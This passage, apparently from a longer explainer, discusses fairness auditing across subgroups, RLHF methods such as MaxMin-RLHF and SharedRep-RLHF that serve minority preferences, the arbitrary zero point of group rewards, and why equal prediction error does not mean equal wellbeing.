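Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu call this fairness gerrymandering in their 2018 paper *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They propose an auditor that searches through every subgroup definable by a chosen family of rules, and looks for the largest value of

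share of the population × gap between the subgroup and everyone

Training then becomes a game in which a learner adjusts the model and the auditor looks for the next violation. This search is computationally hard in the worst case, so the auditor uses approximate methods. Multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population stops a handful of people from dominating the audit, but a group of 0.1% with a gap of 5 points then counts the same as a group of 10% with a gap of 0.05 points.

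Ten yes-or-no characteristics define almost 60,000 subgroups, if each subgroup can require a yes, require a no or ignore the characteristic. Even if all of them were equally satisfied and had enough respondents, about 1,500 would appear significantly less satisfied by chance. An auditor should therefore check any findings on new data. Hashimoto and colleagues add that, in many real tasks, recorded characteristics that capture the hidden groups are difficult to find.

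### Learning from human preferences

Developers of language models use a related objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model averages over groups. If 90% of people prefer response X with a probability of 0.9, and the other 10% prefer it with a probability of 0.1, the reward model learns a probability of 0.82, which is much closer to the majority's preference than to the minority's.

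They also prove a minimum for how much worse the resulting language model suits a group with distinctive preferences than a model trained for that group alone. This minimum rises as the group's share falls. In a small experiment with film reviews, the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. A language model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not make them concise.

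Chakraborty and colleagues instead learn a separate reward for each group, inferring the groups from people's choices if necessary. They then look for

maximum over language models of the smallest group value of (average reward − *β* × distance from the starting model)

where *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority supplied at least roughly 20% of the data. Below that, its reward model had too few comparisons to learn from. Their alternative learns common traits from everyone's choices and uses each group's data only to estimate how much those traits matter to that group. Its win rate was up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's across tasks that included mathematical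 reasoning and dialogue. The minority in the example town makes up 6.25% of people on the frame, so it would need a method like this.

*MPO* (2025) shows that the objective is the same as combining the groups' rewards with the least favourable weights. *Projection Optimization* (2025) derives it as the extreme case of a family of averages, much as a prioritarian rule approaches leximin. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a method by Ramesh and colleagues that applies Group DRO's alternating updates to preference data.

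All these methods that compare rewards depend on where each group's zero point is set. The standard formula for the probability that someone prefers response *y* to *y′* uses only the difference between the two rewards, *r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*). Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards therefore leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but can turn the group with the lowest reward into the group with the highest. Maximin requires knowing who is worse off than whom. Choices between pairs of responses do not show that, so developers have to set the zero by convention.

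### Prediction error and wellbeing

The guarantees for Group DRO and related methods concern loss, which usually means prediction error. A model that predicted everyone's life satisfaction perfectly under policy A would have zero loss in every group, even though the minority had fallen to 5.0 and the people outside the frame to 3.0. Equal accuracy can help an agency find people who need support, but it does not by itself raise their satisfaction.

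Prediction error may not match users' satisfaction. In the autocomplete test, comments suggested that people cared more about correct completions of slang than of common words, but the training loss did not reflect this. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, partly because the groups it protects may differ from those that have suffered discrimination.

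A council could define loss as 10 minus life satisfaction, as in the town calculations. The guarantee would then apply to reported wellbeing, but only if the council knew how each policy would change people's scores. The council would also be using the maximin rule for groups, so the objections to that rule would apply to its choice.

A group's average can also hide its worst-off members. If ten members of a group of 60 score 2 and the other 50 score 8, the group's mean is 7.0, the same as the minority's under policy B. Group DRO would treat the two groups alike unless someone labelled those ten people as a separate group. The method without labels could give them extra weight if they appeared in the survey.
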